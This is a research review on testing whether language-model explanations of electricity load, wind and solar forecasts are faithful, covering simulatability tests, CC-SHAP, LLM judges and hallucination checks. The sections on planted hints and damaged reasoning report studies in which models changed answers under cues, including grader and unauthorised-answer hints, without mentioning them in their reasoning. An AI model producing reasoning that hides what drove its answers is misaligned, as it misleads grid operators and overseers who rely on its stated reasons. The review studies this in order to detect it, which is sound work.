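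The synthetic test is no better in this respect. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the explanation of a random forecast gave at least 68% of the benefit. In the other two, both on M1 series, it made the reader's predictions worse. These shares are rougher estimates, because different explanations may have produced different test series.

The way the system produces its text probably explains much of this. Before the narrator receives any forecast, a language model is told to summarise the trend, cycles and variability of the history and "give hints for the forecaster". Those hints remain useful even when the forecast is random. GPT-4 then turns the finished explanation into a short "tip" for someone forecasting the same series, and the reader sees only the tip. Aksu and colleagues also suggest that the result arises because the pipeline was designed to aid forecasting.

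The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the reader. In a trial on M1 data, Llama-3 predicted DeepAR's forecasts with an error of 0.190 when it had no explanations, against 0.467 for GPT-4. With explanations, Llama-3's error fell only to 0.183, while GPT-4's fell to 0.137. Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because their method needs a reader that benefits from explanations. That choice is reasonable for comparing explanations with each other, but it exaggerates how much a typical reader would gain. Some of GPT-4's improvement may have come from general advice that a better forecaster would not need.

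The remaining third of the benefit depends on the actual forecast, but it could come entirely from describing the forecast's shape. Giving readers a plain description without reasons, such as "rises slightly, then levels off", would help to settle this. If the full explanation did no better than that description, its reasons would have added nothing.

*XForecast* is also not a pure test of narrators without access to the model, because the final prompt includes a preliminary analysis by ShapTime, a Shapley-based method that identifies the time steps most important to the forecast. The prompt also contains the history, the forecast and summary statistics. Aksu and colleagues did not test the narrator with and without the ShapTime analysis, so its contribution is unknown.

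Two studies with people support the scores, but the sample was small and favourable. Aksu and colleagues took 20 examples on which both tests agreed about whether the explanation was useful. In the first study, participants drew their own forecasts with and without each explanation. The useful explanations improved accuracy by 5%, and the others reduced it by 11%. The tests' results matched the effect on people with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second study, participants saw the actual forecast and judged whether the explanation was useful, which gave a kappa of 0.58. Leaving out the examples on which the tests disagreed probably raised both figures. The second figure is less informative than the first, because people who can see the forecast may only be checking that the text matches it.

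### Changing the input

Neither test changes one input while keeping the others fixed, and *XForecast* could not do so because its series come without weather or other inputs. A test of counterfactual simulatability does make such changes. The reader sees the original input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation helps a reader predict its answers to altered inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The paper scores explanations using only the altered inputs for which the explanation supports a clear expectation. Precision is the share of those inputs on which the model's output matches the reader's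 expectation, and generality is how varied the inputs are.

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, which is modest because guessing would be right about half the time. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (a correlation of 0.012). An energy company that chooses a language model by asking customers which explanations they prefer could therefore choose one that misleads them about the forecasting model.

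### A test for hourly load

For the two load models, a revised weather forecast is a natural test. It is also more realistic than many of the altered inputs that SHAP uses. Yesterday's load has already happened and stays the same when the forecast for tomorrow's temperature changes. The steps could be:

1. Choose hours from all seasons, and record the forecaster's inputs and its forecast for each.
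2. Have the narrator explain each forecast.
3. Change the temperature by an amount that weather forecasts really do change by, and adjust any inputs calculated from it.
4. Ask the reader whether the forecast will rise, fall or stay within 1% of its old value, first without the explanation and then with it.
5. Rerun the forecaster and compare.

Rerunning the model is easy. Lukassen and colleagues reran the household model after falsifying its past consumption, though for another purpose. Asking for a direction is more practical than asking for 24 hourly values. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about summaries: a reader can infer from an explanation what a summary will include, but not its exact wording.

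Mayne and colleagues provide a suitable score, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a reader is right 60% of the time without the explanation and 70% with it, the normalised gain is 0.25. The language models in the study scored between 0.11 and 0.37 when explaining their own outputs.

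This test limits how well a narrator without access can do. If the temperature behind the Tuesday forecast of 900 MW is lowered from 30 °C to 20 °C, the right answer is "fall" for the temperature model and "stay" for the other. The reader has the same material in both cases. If it answers "fall" with probability p and "stay" with probability q, its average accuracy over the two models is (p + q)/2, which cannot exceed 50%, however well the narrator writes. A narrator that had rerun each model at a lower temperature could raise the reader's accuracy to 100%.

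Most real cases would not be so evenly matched, and readers could then often predict the forecast from general knowledge. Anyone who knows that air conditioning uses electricity will expect a cooler summer afternoon to lower the load, with or without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language-model readers that predicted how another model would classify texts. On several data sets, readers matched the model more than 70% of the time without explanations or examples. The model had misclassified half the texts, so always giving the true answer would have scored only 50%. Three kinds of explanation did little to improve most readers' predictions. The readers were fairly small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

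When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral labels, readers could no longer rely on general knowledge in this way. But explanations that merely revealed which label stood for which class then scored highest.

A prediction test on load forecasts should therefore include cases where common sense gives the wrong answer. These can come from a forecasting model that receives the temperature but hardly uses it, or from mild weather, when a small fall in temperature could reduce cooling or increase heating. The tester should also try a generic text, such as "hot weather raises demand in summer", and credit the real explanation only for how much it improves predictions over that text.

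The result also depends on how the tester treats inputs that the explanation does not cover. Chen and colleagues leave them out, which can favour a narrator that makes very narrow claims. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required an answer for every input. In their tests with trained students, LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by about 11 points from a baseline of 71%, while none of the other four methods clearly helped on that data. People can evidently learn something about a model from attributions, but the effect depends on the method.

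An average gain can also hide explanations that mislead readers. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations led all five of their readers to the wrong prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that after researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false. A tester who used only one reader could reach the wrong conclusion about a narrator.

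### The tests in newer work

Newer studies give further reason to focus on the information given to the narrator more than on its style. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) had a language model rewrite the most important piece of evidence behind an answer as fluent prose, but the rewritten version gave only very small gains in predicting the model's answers to altered questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison with both people and language models as readers, a design that would also work with grid operators.

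No published study seems to apply any of these tests to written explanations of energy forecasts. This is not very surprising, since *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* found only three primary studies of load forecasting with language models. Some of the necessary tools exist. *ConTex* (2026) searches for changes to a series that would lead a forecaster to a chosen result, and its test data include electricity. In all 16 combinations of forecaster and data set, it reached the chosen results more reliably than a method that optimises each case separately, with a twelfth of the computation or less. A tester could use it to find small changes to a series that alter the forecast substantially, then check whether the explanation would have led a reader to expect their effect.

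*Explainability Assistant* (2026), a chat interface for energy-consumption models, comes closer to giving the language model the access it needs to the energy model. It turns the question "What is the prediction and how to change it?" into two function calls, one to get the prediction and one to find what would change it. The researchers measured how accurately language models translated questions into function calls, and asked energy experts how much they trusted the system, how easy it was to use, how well they understood it and whether they would use it again. They could have tested the experts' understanding directly by asking them to predict the effect of a temperature change before and after using the assistant.

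## When the language model makes the forecast itself

A language model that makes the forecast itself is explaining its own output, but it cannot directly check how it arrived at the numbers, so its reasons may be only a plausible story. Researchers test such reasons by changing the prompt or the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasons imply. Almost all of these tests use quiz questions rather than forecasts.

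### Forecasts with and without reasons

In the wind-power test from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial from July 2026, a language model receives 14 days of readings from one turbine (wind speed, wind direction, temperature and output every ten minutes) and returns its two-day forecast as 288 bare numbers. The researchers compared three prompts:

- the readings with a one-line instruction
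- the readings with some turbine physics, such as output levelling off near 1,500 kW, and a strict output format
- the same physics and format with the readings grouped into 16 levels to shorten the prompt, plus wind speeds for the two days ahead

Each prompt was tested with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fullest prompt gave all three models their lowest two-day error and cut Gemini's average error from 1,031 kW to 190 kW. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, had an error of 351 kW, but its published two-day scores contain a mistake, because the root mean squared error cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error, as it is there. At three hours, however, Claude's error was 1,102 kW with the fullest prompt and 141 kW with only the readings, physics and format.

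The added wind speeds also came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations. An operator working in real time would have only weather forecasts, which are less accurate.

The study therefore had no stated reasons to test. Asking the model for reasons afterwards would not help much, because it could repeat the physics from its prompt whether or not its forecast depended on that physics.

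ElecLoad, which Zhang and colleagues built on a small open model, does give reasons. Before forecasting, it analyzes the direction and timing of each event's effect and how the effects combine. It can split the period into up to four segments, in which case a separate call to the same model forecasts each segment and writes the accompanying report. A checking step can trigger up to two revisions, and a last step can adjust values where segments meet.

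ElecLoad had the lowest error in 13 of 22 comparisons with 14 other methods. On the GEFCom2014 load data, where the researchers had added most of the events artificially, its total absolute error was 6.68% of the load, against 8.18% for the next best method. On the Texas grid, which was not in its training data, the error was 4.33%, slightly worse than the 3.99% of TimesFM-3, a numerical model.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons drove these numbers, though two of their experiments came close. In one, removing the descriptions of several relevant events raised the error on GEFCom2014 from 7.61% to 10.80%. This is good evidence that the descriptions matter, but it does not show whether any particular reason is true. Removing the descriptions also raised the error, from 5.49% to 8.02%, when all the events were irrelevant to the load. That is hard to explain, because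 in a separate test adding irrelevant text changed ElecLoad's error by at most 0.06 percentage points. Some of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from something other than the content of the descriptions.

The other experiment used the same load history with no event, with event A, with event B, and with both. The researchers altered the true load to reflect each event, for example by cutting it by 20% during a demand-response event (when customers reduce consumption on request) and adding half of the reduction back later. They then measured how well ElecLoad estimated the combined effect. These runs also provide nearly everything needed to test ElecLoad's reasons. Its analysis lists the hours that each event should affect, so the researchers could have checked whether adding the event changed the forecast in those hours or in others.

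ElecLoad's training gives little direct incentive for accurate reasons. The final stage rewards low forecast error, low compute use and valid output, so a false reason lowers the reward only if it makes the forecast worse.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, consider language models too unreliable to generate forecast values, although ElecLoad's accuracy weakens that argument. In their system, a numerical model proposes several continuations for each stretch of the forecast. A language model ranks them by how well they fit the written context, and a second language-model call scores complete forecasts from 0 to 9. Any reasons the language model gives can explain why the system preferred one candidate, but not why the numerical model proposed it.

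### Reasoning traces, justifications and tool logs

A reasoning trace, such as ElecLoad's event analysis, is text that the model writes before the forecast. Language models generate each piece of text from all the text before it, so a trace can influence the forecast, but it doesn't have to.

A justification comes after the forecast, so it cannot have influenced that forecast, but it can influence a revised one. If ElecLoad's checking step triggers a revision, the model receives its earlier output for that segment, including the report that explained the first forecast.

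A tool log is a program's record of each tool call, with its inputs and results. For one of the wind forecasts, the log shows a request for wind speeds at the turbine's coordinates on 15 and 16 May 2020, the conversion from hourly to ten-minute steps, and a check that all 288 values lay between 0 and 1,500 kW. Anyone can rerun these steps and compare the results. But the most important step, in which the language model turned the prompt into a forecast, is not a tool call, so the log does not record it. Running the model again produces another forecast, which may differ from the first, and does not reveal how the model produced either one.

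Replay is more useful when a tool computes the answer. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* also describes a system for scheduling electric-car charging, in which the language model passes the request to an optimisation program. On all 20 test days, the system's schedules matched those from running the program directly. The tutorial defines "faithfulness" as the share of numbers in the text that match the tool's results. This is a useful check, but it is narrower than testing whether the text reports what produced a forecast. The measure cannot be applied to the wind forecasts because their values come from the language model, so the tutorial checks only their format and range.

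A log can also reveal stated reasons that have nothing to do with the forecast. If ElecLoad fails to produce valid output and has no complete forecast to fall back on, it repeats the last 24 hours of load. It may already have written an analysis of a heatwave, and a user who saw that analysis next to the numbers could not tell that it played no part in producing them.

### Planted hints and damaged reasoning

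Question answering is convenient for testing reasoning traces because researchers can suggest a wrong answer in the prompt and see whether the model adopts it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) added cues to prompts, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is A. It counted reasoning as unfaithful if a cue changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention the cue. The cues systematically changed answers without appearing in the reasoning.

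In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning instead. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and then had the model answer. If the answer stayed the same after all these changes, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave hints to models trained to reason at length before answering. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time when they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning traces were longer than faithful ones, so a detailed trace can still be unfaithful.

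Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that a language-model judge could assess. By that judge's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor guide to which models did well. A second method of scoring gave quite different results:

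| Hint | Acknowledged, language-model judge (%) | Acknowledged, keywords then judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

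The first method checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint. The second accepts any trace that contains a telling phrase, such as "the professor believes", and uses judges only if it finds none. A trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. An energy company would have to choose between the same two standards, because a trace can list a heatwave alert among its inputs without any statement that the alert raised the forecast.

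DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in 2025. Young's suggested explanations are that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often a load-forecasting model would leave out a real influence.

When a system produces a reasoning trace and a final answer, both matter. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The hint was acknowledged only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A company that shows grid operators only the final answer would therefore hide most of the acknowledgements, and even the full record would miss some influences.

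The hint test applies naturally to load forecasts. A tester could tell the model in the prompt that an earlier run predicted a peak of 1,300 MW for tomorrow, then check whether the forecast moves towards that figure and whether the figure appears in the trace. In Young's study, models were least likely to acknowledge hints about their own earlier answers, so systems that include yesterday's forecast in today's prompt are especially worth testing.

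Testers could also alter ElecLoad's event analysis before it reaches the forecasting step, for example by changing "raises demand" to "lowers demand". If the forecast then fell, the analysis would have influenced it. If the forecast stayed the same, the forecasting step might have ignored the analysis or corrected it, because it also receives the original alert and has to check the analysis against it. A fairer test would introduce an error that the forecasting step can't detect from the original data, such as a different guess about when people will switch on their air conditioning.

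Whether a reasoning trace affects the forecast may depend on how hard the problem is. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports, from tests that inserted errors into traces, that task difficulty affects the causal role of reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises related work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, and other work in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. A load-forecasting model may be able to continue the weekly pattern on an ordinary Tuesday without written analysis, but it is more likely to need that analysis when a heatwave, a football match and a tariff change coincide.

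An accurate forecast does not vouch for the trace either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much each step in a trace depends on earlier steps that do not logically support it. Suppose a trace notes that a heatwave is coming, notes that tomorrow is Saturday, and concludes from the heatwave alone that the peak will rise. If the model's probability of writing that conclusion also depends on the remark about Saturday, the trace has left out part of what produced it. The unfaithfulness score is

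$$U = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

where D₁ is the dependence on earlier steps beyond those that support each conclusion, and D₂ is the dependence on the supporting steps. On mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithful answers went with greater uncertainty, but the link with correctness was weak or inconsistent.

Planted hints test only for influences that the researchers thought of in advance. *Would this change your answer?* describes another approach, which is to look for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?". An operator could ask whether Tuesday's peak will exceed Wednesday's, then ask the reverse. If the model answered yes both times, the operator would know that at least one set of reasons was unreliable, even without knowing the true load.

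### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A forecast and its explanation could always agree even if different internal processes produced them. For example, a model might raise its forecast because the word "alert" appears in the prompt, but attribute the rise to air conditioning. Removing the alert would lower the forecast, as the explanation implies, even though air conditioning played no part.

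They also identify problems with the individual tests. A model cannot be expected to mention a cue it does not recognise. Damaging the reasoning is informative only if the model needs that reasoning, and in Lanham and colleagues' experiments the reasoning improved performance only marginally. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed more widely than they should have if the tests all measured the same property well.

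Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how the prompt contributes to the answer with how it contributes to the explanation. It works as follows:

1. Hide different parts of the prompt and use Shapley values to measure how much each part changes the probability of the answer.
2. Do the same for each word or word fragment in the explanation, and combine the results.
3. Compare the two sets of contributions. The closer they are, the more self-consistent the model.

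Suppose the contributions to a load forecast and its explanation were:

| Part of the prompt | Share of contribution to the forecast | Share of contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave alert | 10% | 80% |
| Last week's load | 80% | 10% |
| Day of the week | 10% | 10% |

The cosine similarity between the two profiles is 0.26, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The forecast relied mainly on last week's load, while the explanation relied mainly on the alert, which is a good reason to doubt the explanation.

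CC-SHAP requires no planted hints and gives a score instead of a pass or fail. But it does not check what the explanation means. An explanation in which the heatwave lowers demand could draw on the alert just as heavily as one in which it raises demand, and could score just as well. CC-SHAP also has the same problem of choosing what to substitute for the parts of the prompt it hides. It needs a lot of computation, too. For a prompt of p tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), Parcalabescu and Frank sample 2p + 1 combinations. The simplest wind prompt contains 8,064 readings, so even at one token per reading the method would need over 16,000 combinations. Grouping the readings by variable or day would reduce that number.

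Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that CC-SHAP measures faithfulness, only that it comes closer to the model's inner workings. There are several replies to their objection:

- Failures still count. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, so a fair test can expose an unfaithful explanation even though it can never certify a faithful one.
- Self-consistency is valuable in itself. *Position* (2026) proposes training models for it, including by changing the factors that a trace called decisive and checking that the model behaves as the trace implies. An operator who wants to know what happens if the heatwave arrives a day late needs exactly this property.
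- Researchers can look inside the model. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the activity in a model's layers into words as it writes each part of a trace, then train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from the result.

The second reply is the most persuasive for energy forecasting, as long as the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model. A model that responds sensibly when testers remove a mild heatwave may not do so for a record-breaking one. Looking inside the model is promising but only partly answers the objection. A classifier needs examples already labelled faithful or unfaithful, and if those labels come from tests of outputs, it learns to reproduce the results of those tests.

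### Removing the heatwave from a load forecast

Suppose a language model forecasts a region's load and writes that a heatwave will raise tomorrow's evening peak. A tester can check this claim without a reader, unlike in a test of counterfactual simulatability:

1. Keep the model version and settings fixed. Run the original prompt 50 times and record the highest load between 5 pm and 9 pm each time.
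2. Remove the heatwave and run the prompt another 50 times.
3. Restore the heatwave, remove an unrelated notice of similar length, and run the prompt 50 more times.
4. Compare the changes in the average peak with the variation between runs of the same prompt.

If the prompt still contains a forecast of 36 °C, deleting the heatwave alert tests only the effect of the alert. To test the effect of the hot weather, the tester also has to replace the temperatures with normal ones for the season, along with any other text that mentions the heat. Both tests are useful because an explanation that credits "the heatwave" could refer to either the alert or the weather.

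The repeated runs matter because a language model can give different forecasts for the same prompt. Suppose the average peak is 1,240 MW with the heatwave and 1,180 MW without it, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 30 MW in both cases. The standard error of the 60 MW difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{50} + \frac{30^2}{50}} = 6\ \text{MW}$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 48 to 72 MW, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. A single run of each prompt would have been far less informative. If the heatwave had no effect at all, two single runs would still differ by 60 MW or more about one time in six, assuming the variation follows a bell curve.

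| Result | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The peak falls by 60 MW, and removing the unrelated notice changes little | The heatwave information raised this forecast, as the text claims | That the model reasoned as described, or that real demand will rise |
| The average peak changes by less than 1 MW | Any effect is probably below about 12 MW, too small for the main reason | That the model ignores heatwaves on other days |
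| The peak clearly rises | The text has the direction wrong for this forecast | Why the model responds in this way |
| Removing the unrelated notice has a similar effect | The forecast is sensitive to edits in general | Whether the heatwave has an effect of its own |

Even the first result does not show whether the written analysis influenced the forecast, because the model could have used the alert directly and produced the same numbers without writing about it. To check, the tester can keep the alert in the prompt, delete the heatwave from the reasoning trace, and have the model continue from there to the forecast. If the peak falls, the numbers depended at least partly on the trace. If the peak falls only when the alert is missing from the prompt, the text is right that the alert influenced the forecast, but there is no sign that the influence passed through the written reasoning.

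The same runs can test more specific claims. If the explanation places the heatwave's effect between 6 pm and 9 pm, removing the heatwave should change the forecast for those hours more than for the morning. If the explanation gives the heatwave as the main reason for a high peak, removing other inputs should change the peak less. Testing several days would show whether the model's reasons are generally reliable or happened to be right once.

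### What EF-LLM's hallucination detection detects

Qiu, Ravishankar and colleagues (2024), in *EF-LLM*, describe their system as the first language model for energy that can detect its own hallucinations. EF-LLM forecasts load, solar and wind power in short sentences that give a range, such as 11–12% of a solar plant's capacity, and a value. To detect hallucinations, the researchers convert each response and the expected answer into vectors and calculate the cosine similarity between them. For solar forecasts, they count any response below 0.8 as a hallucination. (The printed formula subtracts the cosine from 1, which would make similar texts score low, but the paper treats high scores as similar.)

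This method detects responses that depart from the expected wording. Qiu and colleagues interpret an average above 0.9 as meaning that the format is right, even though the numbers may differ. A sentence with the wrong power value can therefore pass, and so could a false reason if it took up little of an otherwise standard response. The hallucinations they found typically consisted of the model's own reasoning, so the method may flag a response because it contains reasons, whether they are true or false.

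The hallucination rate was zero for all three kinds of forecast when training gave equal weight to predicting the range and the value. When the researchers cut the weight on the range to 0.2, the rate for load ranges rose to 22.8%. These figures measure how reliably EF-LLM learned its response format. The comparison also requires an expected answer containing the actual outcome, which is unknown when the forecast is made.

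Another result in the paper could be used to check a forecast when it is made. When EF-LLM predicted the right range, the value it forecast fell within that range 97.87% of the time. When it predicted the wrong range, the value fell within it only 40.32% of the time. If half of all ranges were right, the range would be wrong in about 97% of the cases where the value fell outside it. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning about the forecast, but it doesn't show why the model made that forecast.

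EF-LLM also comes close to running the heatwave test in reverse. In one experiment, it forecast solar output without a weather description, then received a phrase such as "clear turning to heavy rain" and forecast again. The average error of the ranges fell from 16.52 to 14.62 kW. Comparing the two answers shows directly how the forecast changed after the model received the phrase. But asking again can itself change a language model's answer, so a proper test would also ask the model again without giving it new weather information.

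It would also require knowing how much repeated forecasts vary, which Qiu and colleagues do not report. They ran EF-LLM 100 times on identical inputs and concluded from an analysis of variance that its outputs were stable. The test appears to compare the average of each run with the variation within a run, most of which comes from differences between sunny and cloudy hours. Individual forecasts could vary from run to run by more than the effect of a rainstorm without changing that result.

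## Highly rated explanations and their effect on judgements

Few energy researchers test whether explanations are faithful. Having a language model grade each text takes fewer resources, and the grades are usually high. In January 2026, researchers in Germany graded hundreds of explanations of household forecasts this way. In May, they tested whether such explanations improve a reader's judgement. Both studies rely on LLM judges, language models that score explanations or stand in for human readers.

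### 660 explanations of twelve forecasts

For the January study, *From XAI to Stories*, the researchers varied four things to see which of them affect an explanation's score:

- **Forecaster:** XGBoost, a random forest, a simple neural network, or SARIMAX, a classical statistical model for seasonal series. The researchers deliberately made the random forest and the neural network weak.
- **Attributions:** SHAP, LIME or neither.
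- **Narrator:** GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or the much smaller Llama-3-8B.
- **Prompt:** eight versions, from a plain instruction to a procedure that merges seven drafts.

They did not supply attributions for SARIMAX, and they did not give DeepSeek-R1 the two prompts for step-by-step reasoning because it already reasons that way. The remaining combinations, applied to three test weeks, produced 660 explanations.

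GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then scored every text from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the researchers averaged the two scores. Helpfulness here means how well the text lets a lay user judge how close the forecast is likely to be. The results without SARIMAX were:

| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
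| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| Neither | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The only statistically significant difference was in relevance to experts, and it was small. A narrator given no information about how the forecaster worked scored almost as well for accuracy as one given the full SHAP table, and slightly better for helpfulness.

The narrators' scores varied somewhat around these averages. With SHAP, DeepSeek-R1's score for relevance to lay users rose from 4.61 to 4.84, while GPT-4o's stayed about the same. The effective sample is also smaller than 660 texts, because those texts describe only twelve forecasts (four forecasters in three weeks). The main statistical tests nevertheless treat the texts as independent. If one week was unusually easy to explain, that affected 220 texts.

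### What the accuracy score checks

*From XAI to Stories* defines accuracy as faithfulness to the attributions, including correct signs and approximate sizes, but the judges' rubric does not mention signs. A text earns 5 points if it accurately represents "all provided information". Judges are to check the values, input names and error scores that the text mentions, and not to penalise it for lacking information that the narrator never had.

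An explanation written without attributions can still earn full marks if it correctly repeats the forecast, inputs and error scores from the prompt. It might also claim that high consumption last week pushed the forecast up. The judge has no SHAP table to check this against, and the claim fits general knowledge about households. If the attribution for last week was negative, as it was for 9 November, the claim is false, but the score cannot reflect the error.

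The rubric is lenient even when the narrator has a SHAP table, because it checks only what the text mentions. An explanation could leave out the largest attribution, describe three minor ones correctly and still qualify for a 5. The accuracy score is a reasonable check for invented figures, but a score of 4.5 is not evidence that the text describes how the forecaster works.

The scores also don't show how accurate the forecast itself was. In the three test weeks, the neural network missed by 26%, 36% and 32%, while XGBoost missed by only 16%, 4% and 4%. Yet explanations of the neural network's forecasts averaged 4.50 for accuracy and 4.29 for helpfulness, close to XGBoost's 4.56 and 4.43. The helpfulness rubric rewards cues such as error rates and uncertainty ranges, but does not compare them with the energy the household went on to use.

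### Biases of language-model judges

The choice of narrator affected the scores more than anything else. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29 and Llama-3 3.90. But DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, and language models often favour their own writing. Averaging its scores with those of the second judge, GPT-4, halves this bias. If GPT-4 had rated the two leading narrators equally, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to favour its own texts by 0.74 points to produce the whole 0.37-point gap. That would be a large bias when most scores lie between 4 and 5, so some of the lead is probably real. However, DeepSeek-R1 had no lead in accuracy, the easiest quality to check, where it scored 4.71 and GPT-4o scored 4.73.

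*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to settle because a model may prefer its own text simply for being better. The biases also differ between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The 200-word limit in *From XAI to Stories* should have limited the effect of any preference for length.

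Judges can also reward an explanation for staying close to its source's wording. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compares a language model's scores with people's scores for interpretations of what someone had said. The model gave top marks to some interpretations that echoed the original wording but added little meaning, and low marks to inferences that people considered correct. A forecast explanation that repeats its prompt is likely to be overrated in the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that judges' verdicts changed when the explanations changed but the answers stayed the same.

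*XAI-Arena* (2026) cites studies that support using LLM judges, in which their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's on tasks such as summarisation, but it adds that this research has not focused on explanations of models. Agreement with people would still not solve the main problem of judging whether an explanation is faithful, because readers' ratings measure only plausibility.

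Some conclusions about prompts depend on uneven comparisons. *From XAI to Stories* reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning makes explanations worse, because the simplest such prompt averaged 4.17 against 4.35 for the plain instruction. But of these two averages, only the plain instruction's includes DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring narrator. The judges also ranked all eight prompts, which was possible only for GPT-4o and Llama-3. There, the step-by-step prompt did slightly better than the plain one, with an average rank of 3.71 against 3.92.

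### Four tests with no clear benefit

*From XAI to Stories* acknowledges that it measured the quality of explanations, not their usefulness. In the May study, Lukassen and colleagues tested usefulness directly. They kept XGBoost, SHAP and the plain prompt, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explain all 60 test weeks. They relied on the January scores for the quality of these 120 texts, although those scores covered only three of the weeks.

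The same two language models then acted as readers, under the instruction that they had a limited background in machine learning. Across five experiments they made 2,730 judgements, each with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Readers always saw the inputs. In four of the experiments they had to do the following:

- **Guess the size of the error.** Readers saw a forecast and chose whether it had missed by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more. Some saw only the inputs, some also saw the SHAP table, the forecaster's error scores or both, and some saw both plus the explanation.
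- **Guess it with a swapped explanation.** The task was the same, and all readers had the SHAP table and error scores. One group had no explanation, one had the right one, and one had an explanation of a different week.
- **Predict the effect of a change.** The researchers altered the three inputs with the largest attributions, for example by moving a lag up or down by 25% or the week of the year by 13 weeks, and reran XGBoost. Readers predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%.
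- **Learn from examples.** Readers studied the five preceding weeks, including the true consumption, and then guessed the size of the error for a new week. Explanations accompanied the examples for one group but never the new week.

The table compares readers who had the same information apart from the explanation. The last column is the score for always giving the answer that was most often right.

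| Task | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) | Constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the error | 41.7 | 39.2 | 48.3 |
| Guess the error, swapped explanations | 45.0 | 47.9 (another week's: 45.8) | 48.3 |
| Predict the effect of a change | 53.3 | 57.9 | 46.7 |
| Learn from examples | 36.4 | 40.5 | 45.5 |

No difference between having and not having an explanation was statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations do not improve accuracy despite their high scores, and call this a "Quality-Usefulness Gap".

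The last column weakens that conclusion for three of the tasks, because a reader who answered "5–15%" every time would have beaten every group that had to guess the size of an error. The task may be too hard, because the size of an error depends on what the household did that week, and even a perfect account of XGBoost would not reveal whether the family went on holiday. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the text helps a reader understand the forecaster.

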